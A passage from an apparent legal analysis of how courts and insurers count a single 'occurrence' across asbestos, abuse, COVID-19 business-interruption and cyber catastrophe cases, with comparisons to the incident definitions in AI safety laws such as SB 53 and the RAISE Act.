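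Owens-Corning, another maker of insulation, took the same position on more than 85,300 claims, telling one of its insurers that they all came from its decision to make and sell products containing asbestos. The insurer accepted this and began to pay, according to *International Surplus Ins. v. Underwriters at Lloyd* (1994), an Ohio federal court decision. An insurer's agreement is weaker authority than a ruling, but it suggests that people with money at stake found the argument credible.

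### General Electric and the last link

General Electric (GE) sought the same ruling from the New York courts and did not get it. The company designed and made steam turbines with asbestos insulation, which were installed at more than 22,000 sites across the United States. By 2002 it faced over 400,000 claims. Reardon and McGarry (2007) explain in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* that GE was often one of many defendants, so its share of each settlement or judgment averaged only about $1,500. At that average, 400,000 claims would cost $600 million.

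GE's primary policy paid up to $5 million per occurrence, and its excess insurers had to pay only when an occurrence cost more than that. The average claim was 0.03% of that limit. GE and its employees partly owned the primary insurer, EMLICO, which set GE's premiums mainly by the previous year's losses, so the arrangement worked rather like self-insurance. Until 1992, EMLICO treated each claim as a separate occurrence. As the claims multiplied, GE objected, and the two companies agreed to treat all the turbine claims as one occurrence. The excess insurers, who would have had to pay most of the resulting cost, went to court.

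They won at every level. In *Appalachian Ins. Co. v General Elec. Co*, the New York Appellate Division, First Department (2005) held that the occurrence was each person's exposure to asbestos, "the last link in the causal chain". GE's decisions to design, make and sell the turbines without a warning had only created the potential for injury.

New York's highest court agreed unanimously. In *Appalachian Insurance Company v. General Electric Company*, Graffeo (2007) first found nothing in the policy's definition of an occurrence that called for grouping claims. She then departed from Hogan's approach in identifying the incident. GE's failure to warn might explain why people fell ill, but she held that a court must not confuse an incident with its cause, and that the incidents were the exposures. She applied New York's unfortunate-event test only after identifying the incidents. Even if all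 the exposures had a common cause, they had happened at different sites, in different years and for different lengths of time, so each was its own occurrence.

Reardon and McGarry point out that the court still expected some mass injuries to count as one occurrence, such as those caused by the release of a hazardous substance. Unlike a product in 22,000 places, a cloud of gas that drifts over a town is one thing that happens to everyone there.

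Graffeo's use of "incident" could affect how courts read New York's AI law, the RAISE Act. In her analysis, several incidents can form one occurrence if they are close enough together, so an incident is the smaller unit. A judge who followed that usage would read the Act's "single incident" more narrowly than "one occurrence". But Graffeo was explaining an insurance test, and the jury instruction in *Newmont Mines* drew no such distinction.

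### Does the wording explain the difference?

Policy wording explains some of the difference between the Owens-Illinois and GE rulings. The Owens-Illinois policies had a clause that grouped injuries from the same general conditions, and GE's policies did not. Graffeo mentioned such clauses in a footnote as a sign that the parties wanted to combine similar claims.

A dispute over asbestos claims against the glass company Corning shows the limits of this explanation. Corning's policies did have the clause, and Corning argued that the clause grouped the claims. It relied on a 2005 decision about Treesdale, an asbestos manufacturer. In that case the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, considered nearly identical wording and found that the manufacture and sale of the products was a single occurrence.

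In *Mt. McKinley Ins. Co. v Corning Inc*, Bransten (2010) declined to follow the Pennsylvania result, which rested on the cause test that New York's highest court had rejected. She quoted Graffeo's remark that before anyone came into contact with the product, there was only the potential for harm to some unidentified person. But she also said the insurers had overstated New York law by arguing that the clause never groups such claims. A judge has to examine whether it groups the particular claims in question. According to JD Supra, a New York appeals court confirmed in 2012 that asbestos claims are not automatically separate occurrences and that whether they are separate depends on both the policy and the facts.

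More than 2,000 of Corning's claimants joined a lawsuit brought by workers at one factory in Tyler, Texas. Others said they had handled asbestos paper at steel furnaces in several states. The factory workers shared a building and an employer, so under New York's test they have a better case for being grouped than GE's claimants had.

Similar clauses have not helped every policyholder in New York. In 2007, Fried, a trial judge, refused to group claims against ExxonMobil over polybutylene, a plastic used in water pipes, even though the policies combined damage from the same general conditions at each location. Customers had bought and installed the products on different dates, and the damage had appeared at different times. The Delaware Supreme Court later did group claims over DuPont's plumbing resin.

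The wording matters, but courts that apply different tests can read the same words and reach opposite results. Insurers have argued both for and against treating asbestos claims as one occurrence. In Treesdale, the insurer wanted one occurrence because another clause would then stop the policyholder from combining the limits of successive policies. Mealey's (2022) reported in August that an insurer in Pennsylvania was again arguing that asbestos claims were one occurrence, a position Aetna had opposed in 1984.

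### Panels, birdseed and cattle feed

Asbestos defendants sold their products for years, so it is hard to say what would count as a single act of selling. The choice of what to count is clearer in cases about smaller batches of defective goods.

In 1969 and 1970, Champion International sold vinyl-covered panels, which it had bought from a supplier, to makers of houseboats, trailers, motor homes and campers. The panels soon split apart. Champion's primary insurance policy paid up to $100,000 per occurrence, with a $5,000 deductible for each, according to the opinion in *Champion International Corporation v. Continental Casualty Company*. With 1,400 claimants, a separate deductible for each could have totaled $7 million.

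Moore (1976), writing for the majority of a federal appeals court, found one occurrence. The loss therefore far exceeded the primary policy's limit, and the excess insurer, Continental, had to pay $1 million plus interest.

Newman dissented. He had some sympathy with the attempt to get Champion its money, but he thought the majority had misread the policy and warned that the decision could later deny other policyholders large sums. A company with a few expensive claims and a low deductible would want each claim counted as a separate occurrence, and an insurer could now cite *Champion* against it. He also argued that "exposure to conditions" means physical contact with something like heat, moisture or radiation, so it does not cover boats fitted with badly made panels.

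Five years earlier, in *Maurice Pincoffs v. St. Paul* (1971), another federal appeals court had counted each sale as a new occurrence. An importer sold pesticide-contaminated birdseed to eight dealers, who resold it, and birds died. The importer had not contaminated the seed but became liable by selling it, so the court counted eight occurrences.

*Pincoffs* and *Champion* are hard to reconcile. Both policyholders had resold someone else's bad product to several businesses, and both courts looked at what the policyholder had done, not at the number of final victims. Yet the *Pincoffs* court counted each sale separately, while the *Champion* majority treated the sales as a whole. If Hogan had followed *Pincoffs* in the Owens-Illinois case, he would have had to count a decade of Kaylo sales.

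*Michigan Chemical v. American Home* (1984) comes between them. The company made a fire retardant and a mineral supplement for animal feed. In 1973, it mistakenly sent a feed supplier the retardant instead of the supplement. Farmers across Michigan gave the poisoned feed to their animals, and tens of thousands of animals had to be killed. The federal appeals court held that each mistaken shipment was one occurrence, even if it ruined hundreds of farms. The evidence did not settle whether there had been one such shipment or two, so the judges sent the case back to the trial court to decide.

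This rule makes the count depend on the number of shipments, which no farmer could have noticed. If the same quantity of poison reached the same farms in three trucks instead of one, the number of occurrences would change even though the harm would be the same. But a shipment is much easier to count than a "decision to sell", because it has a date and a place.

### One priest, one child, six years

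Abuse cases raise a different problem from product cases because a person deliberately causes the harm. The institution is liable for hiring that person or failing to supervise them.

A priest in Queens, New York, allegedly abused a girl from August 1996 to May 2002, in a church, in his car and in two homes. The Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn settled her lawsuit for $2 million in 2007. Its insurer, National Union, had sold it yearly policies that covered up to $750,000 per occurrence after the Diocese paid the first $250,000. The Diocese argued that the abuse was one occurrence and that it could claim the whole settlement under two of these policies, up to their combined limit of $1.5 million.

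New York's highest court ruled for the insurer in 2013, but its five participating judges split three ways on how to count the occurrences. Rivera (2013), in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v National Union Fire Ins. Co*, wrote for three of them and found multiple occurrences. An assault in a rectory in 1996 and one in a car in 2002 were not close in time or place, and they did not form an unbroken chain. She contrasted them with an earlier case in which a car hit one vehicle, bounced off and hit another an instant later. The Diocese relied on the familiar wording about "continuous or repeated exposure" to harmful conditions. Rivera quoted another court's remark that a priest is "a sentient being" and thought the wording was meant for things like asbestos in the air.

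Graffeo, who had written the GE opinion six years earlier, thought Rivera had misapplied it. The GE court had treated each worker's contact with asbestos as one incident, even if it lasted for years. By the same reasoning, she argued, a child's repeated exposure to one badly supervised priest was one incident. The girl's mother cooked at the rectory at least five days a week and brought her along, and the girl said the abuse happened on almost every visit. Graffeo saw no significant gap that could divide the abuse into separate incidents. She would have applied a single $250,000 retention to the whole six years.

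The remaining judge, Smith, agreed with Graffeo that there was one occurrence, but he would have applied a new retention every year. He illustrated the difference with a priest who abuses one victim 20 times over five years, under five yearly policies. The table gives the number of retentions in his example. The last column estimates what the Diocese's two policies would have paid if the $2 million were split equally across the seven policy years and if the policies covered the abuse, which was still in dispute.

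| Judge | Occurrences | Retentions in Smith's example | Payment under two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera | One for each act | 20 | Probably nothing |
| Smith | One, with a new retention each year | 5 | About $71,000 |
| Graffeo | One, with a single retention | 1 | About $321,000 |

All five judges agreed on dividing the loss among the years, so even Graffeo's approach would have produced far less than $1.5 million. Each year's share is about $286,000. Under Rivera's approach, that share would have to be divided again among the year's many assaults, and no assault's portion would probably exceed $250,000.

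Rivera's count has a practical weakness, because the victim could not say exactly when and where each assault took place, so nobody could have counted the occurrences. Rivera used this uncertainty as a reason to spread the loss evenly across the years. Smith and Graffeo both objected that courts treat one continuous harm this way, not several separate ones.

Only three judges supported the view that each act was separate, one short of the four needed for a binding ruling from that court, but lower courts have followed it. In 2017, a New York trial judge considered claims that foster care agencies linked to the same diocese had placed ten children with an abusive foster mother over 22 years. Mondaq's *New York Court Finds Multiple Occurrences in Coverage Dispute Involving Abuse Claims* reports that the judge relied on Rivera's reasoning and required the diocese to bear several retentions in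 each year.

### By victim, by year or by the failure to supervise

Graffeo reviewed cases from other states and found none involving a single child in which the court had counted each act of abuse separately. Most courts had counted by victim, or by victim and policy year.

Courts that count by victim often reason that each one suffered a distinct attack. In *H.E. Butt Grocery v. National Union* (1998), an employee assaulted two children in a supermarket a week apart. The company argued that its poor supervision had caused both assaults. The federal appeals court counted two occurrences because, when an intentional wrong follows negligence, a court "cannot look past the immediate cause of the damage". Virginia's highest court also counted each victim as a separate occurrence in a 1995 case about an employee who had assaulted several people.

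Other courts counted by both victim and year. In a 1994 Louisiana case, two priests had abused 31 children over seven years. The court counted one occurrence per child for each policy year in which that child was abused, regardless of the number of priests. If every child had been abused in all seven years, there would have been 217 occurrences.

Harm to many victims can count as one occurrence if the court treats the failure to supervise as the occurrence. In *Washoe County v. Transcontinental Insurance* (1994), a Nevada county had licensed a day care center without properly checking it, and an employee there abused dozens of children. Nevada's highest court held that the county's negligence was a single occurrence. There was also only one offender, but the court based its count on the county's negligence. If the county had negligently licensed two centers, the same reasoning would probably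 have produced two occurrences.

### How far up the chain a court looks

These cases make more sense as points along one chain of events. A company decides to sell a product, ships it, people come into contact with it, and they are hurt. An institution fails to supervise someone, a child comes under that person's power, and the assaults follow. The chain usually starts with one decision and ends with many injuries, so a court tends to count more incidents when it looks at a later point in the chain.

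| Case | What the court counted | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Owens-Illinois | Manufacture and sale of the product | 1 |
| Washoe County | Negligent licensing | 1 |
| Michigan Chemical | Mistaken shipments | One for each shipment |
| Pincoffs | Sales to dealers | 8 |
| General Electric | Each person's exposure | One for each claimant |
| H.E. Butt | The assaults on each child | 2 |
| Diocese of Brooklyn (three judges) | Each assault | One for each act |

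These results depend more on whether the court looks at the policyholder's own earlier decision or at the last act before the injury than on the number of victims, the type of product or the distance between the injuries. The Pennsylvania court in the Baumhammers case and the Florida court in *Koikos* differed in the same way.

The Pennsylvania court thought that a liability policy insures the policyholder's own conduct, so the occurrence should be something the policyholder had some control over. According to IRMI, the judges added that an insurer would have no basis for setting premiums if the amount of cover depended on what an "unfettered shooter" chose to do. The opposing argument is that negligence alone hurts nobody. A badly supervised employee may never assault anyone, and a turbine without a warning label may never make anyone ill, so the occurrence should be the assault or exposure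 that harmed the victim. For the AI laws, the closest equivalent to the policyholder's conduct would be the decision to release a model.

*Interstate Fire v. Archdiocese of Portland* (1994) does not fit this explanation. A priest had abused one boy over four policy periods. Under the upstream view, there would be one occurrence, the failure to supervise, and under the last-act view, one for every assault. The federal appeals court found four, one for each policy period. It held that the occurrence was the boy's exposure to a badly supervised priest, not the negligence or each assault, and it divided that exposure because the policy covered only what happened "during the policy period". Rivera cited the case in support of multiple occurrences. Graffeo replied that Rivera had misunderstood it, since the judges in the Portland case had combined all the abuse within each year.

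In *State Farm v. Elizabeth N.* (1992), a California day care case, the court found one occurrence for each child, as Graffeo reads the decision. Yet it traced the abuse to the owner's negligent supervision, which should have produced a single occurrence for all of them. Tracing harm back to the policyholder's negligence therefore does not always combine different victims' injuries into one occurrence, because a court can say that the policyholder failed each victim separately.

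A rival explanation is Murray's complaint that judges pick the count that suits the outcome they want. The treatise *Critical Issues in CGL* says that few areas of law "seem as result-oriented as this one". Owens-Illinois and Champion are consistent with this, since both would have recovered little or nothing under a high count. Newman's remark about sympathy suggests that he saw it happen firsthand. But the Treesdale decision used the same upstream reasoning as Hogan and left the policyholder with less money. GE and the Diocese of Brooklyn also lost, under a test that New York had adopted long before either dispute. Sympathy for the policyholder may decide some close cases, but the point in the chain where the court starts to count predicts the results better.

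## When the cause spreads: COVID-19 losses

Incidents are harder to count when a virus causes the harm. Everyone who catches it can pass it on, so each new illness is both an injury and a possible cause of more. Asbestos manufacturers and negligent institutions, by contrast, made decisions that a court could treat as the start of the harm.

English courts met this problem in claims for business interruption, which is insurance for income that a firm loses when something disrupts its trade. On March 20, 2020, the British government told pubs, bars and restaurants to close because of COVID-19. Stonegate, which ran about 760 of them, claimed that the pandemic would cost it roughly £1.2 billion in all. Its policy covered losses from infectious disease, but only up to £2.5 million for all losses that "arise from, are attributable to or are in connection with a single occurrence". Butcher (2022),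 in *Stonegate v MS Amlin and ors*, had to decide how many times that limit applied. One virus had reached Britain with many travelers, infected people all over the country and led to several government orders, which shut hundreds of premises. The count could follow any of these:

| What is counted | Number | Most the insurers could owe |
|---|---|---|
| First human infections in Wuhan, taken together | 1 | £2.5 million |
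| Government decisions of March 16 and March 20 | 2 | £5 million |
| Stonegate's venues | About 760 | £1.9 billion |

The highest count would have made the limit almost irrelevant, since £1.9 billion is more than Stonegate claimed.

Butcher ruled on two other claims under the same standard form on the same day. *Greggs v Zurich* (Butcher, 2022) concerned a claim of more than £150 million by Greggs, a bakery chain with 2,235 shops. In *Various Eateries v Allianz* (Butcher, 2022), a restaurant company with ten insured venues claimed at least £16.3 million. In each of the three cases, the insurers had paid £2.5 million and said they owed nothing more for business interruption because all the losses came from one occurrence.

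### Causing a loss and grouping losses

Whether the disease caused a loss is a separate question from whether several losses share one limit. The UK Supreme Court had answered the first question in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a test case that Britain's financial regulator brought against several insurers. Many policies covered only disease near the premises, for example within 25 miles. But the government had responded to cases all over the country and would have done the same if one town had had none, so it was hard to say that the local cases had made any difference.

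The majority's solution, which Butcher quotes, was to treat each case of COVID-19 as "a separate and equally effective cause" of the government's response, so a policyholder needed only one case within the area. Suppose a parliament debates any petition that gets 100,000 signatures, and 300,000 people sign one. No single signature was necessary, but it would be odd to say that none of them caused the debate.

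The majority also held that each person's illness was a separate occurrence. If a visitor infected a whole household on one day, that might be one occurrence, but cases caught in different towns, on different days and from different sources could not be grouped together. Lord Briggs, in the minority on this point, thought "occurrence" could also describe a whole pandemic, just as it can describe a hurricane that moves across a region for days.

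Stonegate's insurers relied on the causation ruling to argue that if any one case had caused all the losses, then all the losses were connected with that case, and a single case is plainly a single occurrence. Butcher found the argument plausible at first but rejected it. The cases had produced a response only because there were so many of them, and no particular case stood out as linking the losses. In the same way, nobody would pick out one signature as the event that led to the debate.

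California's SB 53 also treats causation and aggregation as separate questions, so showing that a model materially contributed to thousands of injuries would not show that the injuries came from a single incident.

### From a market in Wuhan to a pub in Britain

The insurers proposed 19 possible occurrences in the Stonegate case and 18 in the Various Eateries case. Butcher asked whether each was an occurrence, whether it had a causal link to the losses, and whether it was too remote from them.

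| Candidate | A single occurrence? | Close enough to the losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation that created the virus | No | No |
| First human infections in Wuhan | Yes | No |
| Spread of the disease through Wuhan | No | No |
| Arrival of the virus in the UK | Butcher: no; Court of Appeal: yes | No |
| Point at which an epidemic became inevitable | No | Did not arise |
| Any one case in Britain | No | Did not arise |
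| Government decisions of March 16 and March 20 | Yes | Yes |

On the evidence in the Stonegate case, the virus probably jumped from animals to people at one market in Wuhan in late 2019. It made at least two successful jumps, and possibly as many as 15. Butcher still regarded the first infections as one occurrence, because they happened in one place within a short time. He also accepted that Stonegate's losses would not have happened without them. But he found the infections too remote from the losses, because they happened on another continent some months earlier, and the disease then had to take hold in China and reach Britain, and the government and the public had to react.

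The "tipping point" argument failed at an earlier stage. Butcher held that a tipping point is a judgment about many cases of disease, not something that happens at a time and place. Two epidemiologists had disagreed about when an epidemic in Britain became inevitable, largely because they defined an epidemic differently and made different assumptions about what governments could have done.

He also limited the imaginary observer to what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known in March or April 2020, whereas Rix had relied on the true facts. His reason was that business-interruption insurance exists to supply money quickly. The limit ruled out some candidates that depended on specialist genetic knowledge. An AI developer with a reporting deadline would face a similar constraint.

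Only the Various Eateries case reached the Court of Appeal, because Stonegate and Greggs settled. In January 2024, Lord Justice Males, writing for the court, upheld Butcher's result but disagreed with him about the arrival of the virus. The experts in the Greggs case had agreed that more than 2,000 separate introductions started Britain's first wave, and Butcher thought no single arrival could be linked to the whole epidemic. Males thought the arrival could be one occurrence even if many infected people had come at much the same time, but he found it too remote from the restaurants' losses. The virus arrived in January, when an epidemic that would make the government intervene was far from certain, and the losses began in late February.

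According to Deacon, Dalley and Stanford (2024), Males also explained how to judge remoteness in *Various Eateries Trading Ltd v Allianz Insurance Plc*. The court looks for an event that gives a "meaningful explanation" of the loss, which need not be its main cause. Distance in time or place counts against an event, and so does a series of later steps that might never have happened. The test is stricter if the contract requires a strong causal link. The phrase "in connection with" requires only a weak one, but even under that wording the first infections in Wuhan were too remote.

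Like the unities, this leaves a lot to the trial judge, and 2TG's *Summary note of the Court of Appeal judgment* (2024) reports that Males called the exercise partly intuitive. No fixed number of months or miles decides whether losses belong to one event. The World Trade Center dust claims counted as part of one event despite the long clean-up, but that dust came directly from the towers. The virus closed a restaurant in London only after thousands of further infections and a political decision.

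### Orders, renewals and a nine-month plan

On March 16, the British, Scottish and Welsh governments agreed to tell people to avoid pubs and restaurants. Four days later, they agreed to close them. Butcher accepted each decision as a single occurrence. Stonegate objected that a decision cannot be an occurrence, but Butcher saw no reason for such a rule, and the Court of Appeal later agreed with him in the case about Sky's roof. He also refused to apply a separate limit to each pub, because the policy insured one company's business, and to a company with pubs all over the country, a national decision was one event. He compared Stonegate to the admiral at headquarters in Kerr's example.

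The insurers wanted larger units and argued that all the measures from March 16 to March 26, including the full lockdown, formed a "single continuum". Butcher disagreed, because the measures grew more severe and each mattered in its own right. In an earlier case about luxury cruises, a judge had grouped six months of official warnings after September 11 as one occurrence, but those warnings repeated one message about one event. Renewing the lockdown rules also only repeated them, so it did not create a new occurrence. The Court of Appeal agreed, though Mishcon de Reya's *Various Eateries* (2024) notes that the answer might have been different if the rules had been set to expire unless ministers renewed them.

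Zurich, Greggs's insurer, went further and argued that everything the UK's four governments did from March to December was one occurrence because it followed a coordinated plan. The governments worked closely together in March and April. But in May England began telling people to "stay alert" while the other three nations still told them to stay at home, and their rules diverged further over the summer. Butcher concluded that the measures were a series of responses to changing conditions, and that their common origin did not make them one occurrence.

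For Various Eateries, Butcher accepted five government actions as occurrences: the two March decisions, early closing in September, a system of regional tiers in October and a second lockdown in November. Five limits would come to £12.5 million, but the company probably could not collect all of it. In the Stonegate ruling, he said that any loss connected with both March decisions belonged to the first. Deacon and colleagues, who acted for Allianz, conclude that one limit should cover all of the restaurants' losses from March until early closing began in late September.

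The Court of Appeal left open whether losses from before any government action could be grouped under one event, the virus's arrival. If they can, the arrival could link the losses in early March even though it was too remote from those in April.

Greggs's settlement gives some idea of what the dispute was worth. Mishcon de Reya report that the terms were confidential but the company's accounts showed an additional £16.3 million. With the £2.5 million it had already received, that comes to about an eighth of its claim.

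### One catastrophe and a seven-day clause

A contract that uses a different word can group losses from the whole outbreak. Covéa insured nurseries and other childcare businesses, which the government closed on March 20, 2020. It paid their claims and sought the money from its reinsurer, UnipolSai, under a contract that covered losses arising from one "catastrophe". In September 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled for Covéa. Law360's *England and Wales Court of Appeal* (2024) reports that the judges upheld a recovery of £69.3 million and held that a catastrophe does not have to be sudden or cause physical damage. According to HFW's *Reinsurance, catastrophes and hours clauses*, English courts had not considered the word's meaning before this case.

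The result is close to Lord Briggs's view that a pandemic can be one thing, like a hurricane. It does not contradict the Stonegate ruling, because the contracts used different words. It also gives a US state little help with the AI laws, because although they call the risk "catastrophic", they group harm by "incident", which is much closer to "occurrence" than to "catastrophe".

The reinsurance also had an "hours clause", which limited cover to "individual losses" within 168 hours, or seven days. UnipolSai argued that it owed only for income the nurseries lost during that week. They stayed closed until July, so if a nursery lost income steadily over about 15 weeks, this reading would have cut the claim to roughly a fifteenth. The court rejected this argument. Law360's *English Appellate Court Rules Against Reinsurer In COVID-19 ‘Catastrophe’ Case* (2024) explains that the clause does not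 exclude a loss that keeps growing more than 168 hours after it first occurs.

Under the clause, losses must therefore begin within the seven-day period but can continue after it. This helped Covéa because one national order had closed the nurseries on the same day. If local councils had closed them in different weeks, a single seven-day period could not have covered all the closures.

### Choosing where to stop

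A cause that spreads by itself has no natural boundary. Nobody saw the pandemic begin or could name the day it became unstoppable. The judges in the three business-interruption cases settled on government decisions instead, because these had dates and were the direct reason the businesses closed.

That boundary worked because the policies covered lost trade, but it would not work for counting deaths, because the closure orders did not make anyone ill. If someone released a pathogen at an airport with an AI model's help, the release would be a stronger candidate for a single incident than the Wuhan infections were for a single occurrence. The release would be a deliberate act, and people would die from the infection itself, without a government decision in between. A developer could still argue that deaths a year later on another continent were too remote. It could also argue that SB 53 uses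 the phrase "arising from", which on Males's reasoning requires a closer link than "in connection with".

A computer worm is like the COVID-19 virus in that each infected machine can attack others, and the victims may have only the code in common. It may also be impossible to say when the worm got out of control. But a person or AI model has to release it, often at a time recorded in computer logs, and it can spread worldwide in hours. The code usually does the damage directly, whereas much of the pubs' loss came from the response to the disease. These differences make it easier to treat one release as one event. That would be harder if the attacker released the worm hundreds of times, which would be more like the virus's many arrivals in Britain, or if firms lost money by shutting down their own systems as a precaution.

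## How insurers define a cyber catastrophe

Cyber insurers have tried to define in advance what links the losses from a worm or a software flaw. One flaw in a popular program can harm thousands of companies on the same day, in different countries and industries. Because the victims don't share a location, an insurer can't use a map to estimate how much it could lose at once. It needs another way to link the losses, and it has to agree on it with its reinsurers before an incident happens.

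Gallagher Re's *The risk of a cyber catastrophe* explains that insurers have no universally accepted definition of a cyber catastrophe because the industry has never experienced a truly systemic one.

### Why reinsurers need the count

Insurers pass on about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, a far larger share than in older lines of business, according to Pain's *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (2024). The most common contract is a quota share, under which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of every claim, so nobody has to count events. But Howden Re's *Into the cyberverse* (2025) estimates that the average percentage passed on in this way fell from 57% to 45% in five years, as insurers put more of their money into contracts that cover extreme losses and often pay per event.

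Suppose 300 of an insurer's customers each lose $1 million through the same flaw. A reinsurer with a 45% quota share pays $135 million, however many events the losses count as. Under a contract that pays up to $200 million above the first $100 million of each event, the reinsurer pays $200 million if the losses count as one event and nothing if they count as 300.

Catastrophe bonds raise the same problem. Investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe happens. A Geneva Association table shows that AXIS, Chubb and Beazley issued $365 million of tradable cyber bonds in late 2023, all of which pay per occurrence. Pain reports that most such bonds start to pay only when a loss reaches $500 million or more, so a string of smaller losses would not trigger them. Beazley kept the per-occurrence structure for a $300 million bond that runs to the end of 2028, according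 to The Royal Gazette.

Pain also found that varied event definitions deter investors, who cannot be sure what they are insuring. Chubb likewise argues that the reinsurance market needs a clear definition before it can develop.

### What can link the losses

Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026) is unusually explicit. It removes cover for almost all claims from a "Widespread Event", which has to meet two conditions. The attack must share at least one of these things with attacks on the insurer's other customers:

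- "the same actor or a coordinated group of actors";
- the same attack vector, meaning the method or combination of methods;
- the same vulnerability;
- the same affected vendor or group of vendors.

It must also hit 150 other customers, within 90 days of the first discovery.

Since one link is enough, the first condition is very easy to meet. Read literally, it links attacks by two unconnected gangs if both break in with stolen passwords. A policyholder would reply that such a common method doesn't link the attacks, and American courts usually read exclusions narrowly. The wording leaves out attacks that trick the customer into taking a further step, such as approving a payment. Illinois courts draw a similar line when they treat losses as separate because a human act intervened.

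The second condition depends on how many of the victims the insurer covers. If an attack hits 3,000 companies, an insurer that covers 10% of them has 300 affected customers and can refuse to pay, while an insurer with the same wording that covers 3% has 90 and cannot. The 400 thefts in the earlier example would clearly have a common actor, but they would be a Widespread Event only if at least 151 of the firms held this policy.

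Chubb sorts attacks mainly by how they reach their victims. Its *Widespread Events* (2021) lists attacks through trusted software, attacks on severe flaws that only criminals know about, and attacks on severe flaws that are public but unpatched. A fourth category covers everything else, including cloud outages and attacks carried out "concurrently or automatically" against many victims. Chubb does not exclude these events, but the schedule in its *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022) has a separate limit for each category and a percentage of the loss that the policyholder bears. If a company had £5 million of ordinary cover but only £1 million for one of these categories, the classification alone could cost it £4 million.

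In Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events*, an executive describes a systemic event as one that "impacts multiple entities in a single act". His example is an attacker exploiting a flaw in file-transfer software that thousands of businesses use. The attacker would still have to break into each business's system, so "single act" seems to mean the use of one flaw, however many break-ins follow. A state could quote this to show that people in the industry can see many thefts as one act, but the support would be modest because the executive was promoting a product, not interpreting a contract.

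A definition can also rely on shared malicious code. Beazley's *Addressing catastrophic cyber risk* singles out contagious malware in an operating system, but only if it does major harm to the functioning of a state by disrupting an essential service. Shared code links separate harms more strongly when a program copies itself from one machine to the next than when separate criminals buy or rent the same program.

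The simplest link between losses is a common provider. The insurer Hannover Re has sponsored a series of bonds, called Cumulus Re, that pay after a long cloud outage. Wells (2026), in *Parametrix places $35m cloud outage cat bond for Hannover Re*, reports that the latest one covers sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Payment doesn't depend on establishing whether someone caused the outage, or who it was.

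### Minimum hours and maximum hours

The waiting period in a cyber contract sets the shortest disruption that counts. The earlier Cumulus Re bonds required an outage of more than 24 hours, and Artemis noted that a partial failure of Amazon Web Services was too short to meet that test. Artemis understands that the 2026 terms differ somewhat. Beazley's wording on cloud outages applies only after 72 hours.

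Hours clauses, like those in Sky's and Covéa's contracts, set a maximum period instead. Pain writes that they typically apply to cloud outages but are much harder to use for ransomware or phishing, because those losses may come to light slowly. Kovrr, a modeling firm, suggests in *Cyber catastrophes explained* that a cyber clause could allow one to six months, the time it thinks a catastrophe typically takes to spread and subside.

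The length of the window would largely determine how many of the 400 thefts are counted together. If they happened steadily over three months, a 72-hour window would contain about 13 thefts worth $39 million, and a seven-day window about 31 worth $93 million. A 90-day window would contain nearly all of them, worth more than $1 billion.

### NotPetya, MOVEit and CrowdStrike

Three well-known cases show where the definitions disagree.

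NotPetya (2017) was malicious code that entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread by itself. It was the first event in an index of insured cyber losses run by the data firm PCS. The index includes events that affect many policyholders and cause at least $250 million in insured losses (Insurance Journal, 2018).

In 2023, a criminal group used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from its users. The theft affected more than 2,000 organizations and the personal data of about 64 million people, according to Computer Weekly.

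In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed customers' computers by sending them a faulty update, with no attacker involved. Pain reports that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed.

A second index, which PERILS runs with the insurers' consortium CyberAcuView, has a higher threshold. PERILS describes it as covering US cyber incidents that affect "more than one insurer and more than one policyholder" and cost the industry over $500 million. That description sets a minimum size but, like SB 53, does not define when several losses count as one incident.

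| Definition | NotPetya | MOVEit | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston Casualty Company | Yes, if it hit enough customers | Yes, if it hit enough customers | No, because nobody hacked anything |
| Chubb | Yes, through trusted software | Yes, through an unknown flaw | Probably, in the fourth category |
| PERILS index | Yes, if it had existed | Apparently too small | No, under the rules at the time |
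| Beazley's malware wording | Possibly, given the harm in Ukraine | No | No |
| Cumulus Re bonds | No | No | Probably not |

Only NotPetya fits most of the definitions, although Chubb considers how the code got in, while Beazley considers how it spread and whom it hurt.

The disagreement over MOVEit is mainly about size. Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index* quotes CyberAcuView's Camillo as saying that NotPetya would have exceeded $500 million, but that no event since 2019 had. He spoke at the launch in September 2023, about four months after the thefts, so later claims may have changed the total. One group used one flaw to steal from thousands of MOVEit victims, and by most tests the shared group and flaw are strong links. MOVEit seems to have been left out of the index because the average loss was small.

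The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so whether it could count as a catastrophe depends on whether the definition requires an attacker. The index covered only malicious events until October 1, 2024, about ten weeks after the outage, when PERILS extended it to accidents (PERILS 2024). Pain thought the losses were unlikely to be large enough to trigger a payout from any of the recent bonds, but found that some investors had not realized that an accident could count.

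### When nobody knows who did it

A rule that depends on the attacker's identity is hard to apply quickly. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia's military for NotPetya in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack. Criminals also lie about what they have done, and many attackers are never identified.

An insurer can count attacks by vulnerability even when nobody can identify the attackers, which it can't do when counting by actor, but this can group attacks by unrelated attackers. Suppose one gang uses a flaw in payroll software to rob 100 of Houston Casualty's customers. The flaw becomes public, and a second gang uses it to rob another 100. Counting by actor gives two sets of 100 attacks, neither of which reaches the threshold of 150 other customers. Counting by vulnerability gives 200 related attacks, so all 200 victims lose their cover.

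An insurer can reasonably count the two gangs' attacks together because it has to pay all 200 claims from the same capital. Kovrr defines a catastrophe as starting with a disruption at a provider or in a technology and then replicating, and it presents not having to identify the attacker as an advantage of this definition. However, the definition misses attackers who pick their victims one by one.

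In 2025, the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a nonprofit that rates major cyber events, counted attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as one event. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* gives its reasons: one group was probably responsible, both companies disclosed the attacks in late April, and the methods were similar. The same group claimed an attack on Harrods, but CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports that the CMC excluded that attack because too little was known about its cause and impact. The CMC's approach resembles Kerr's "unities", since it combines several kinds of evidence and can rely on a probable identification of the attacker.

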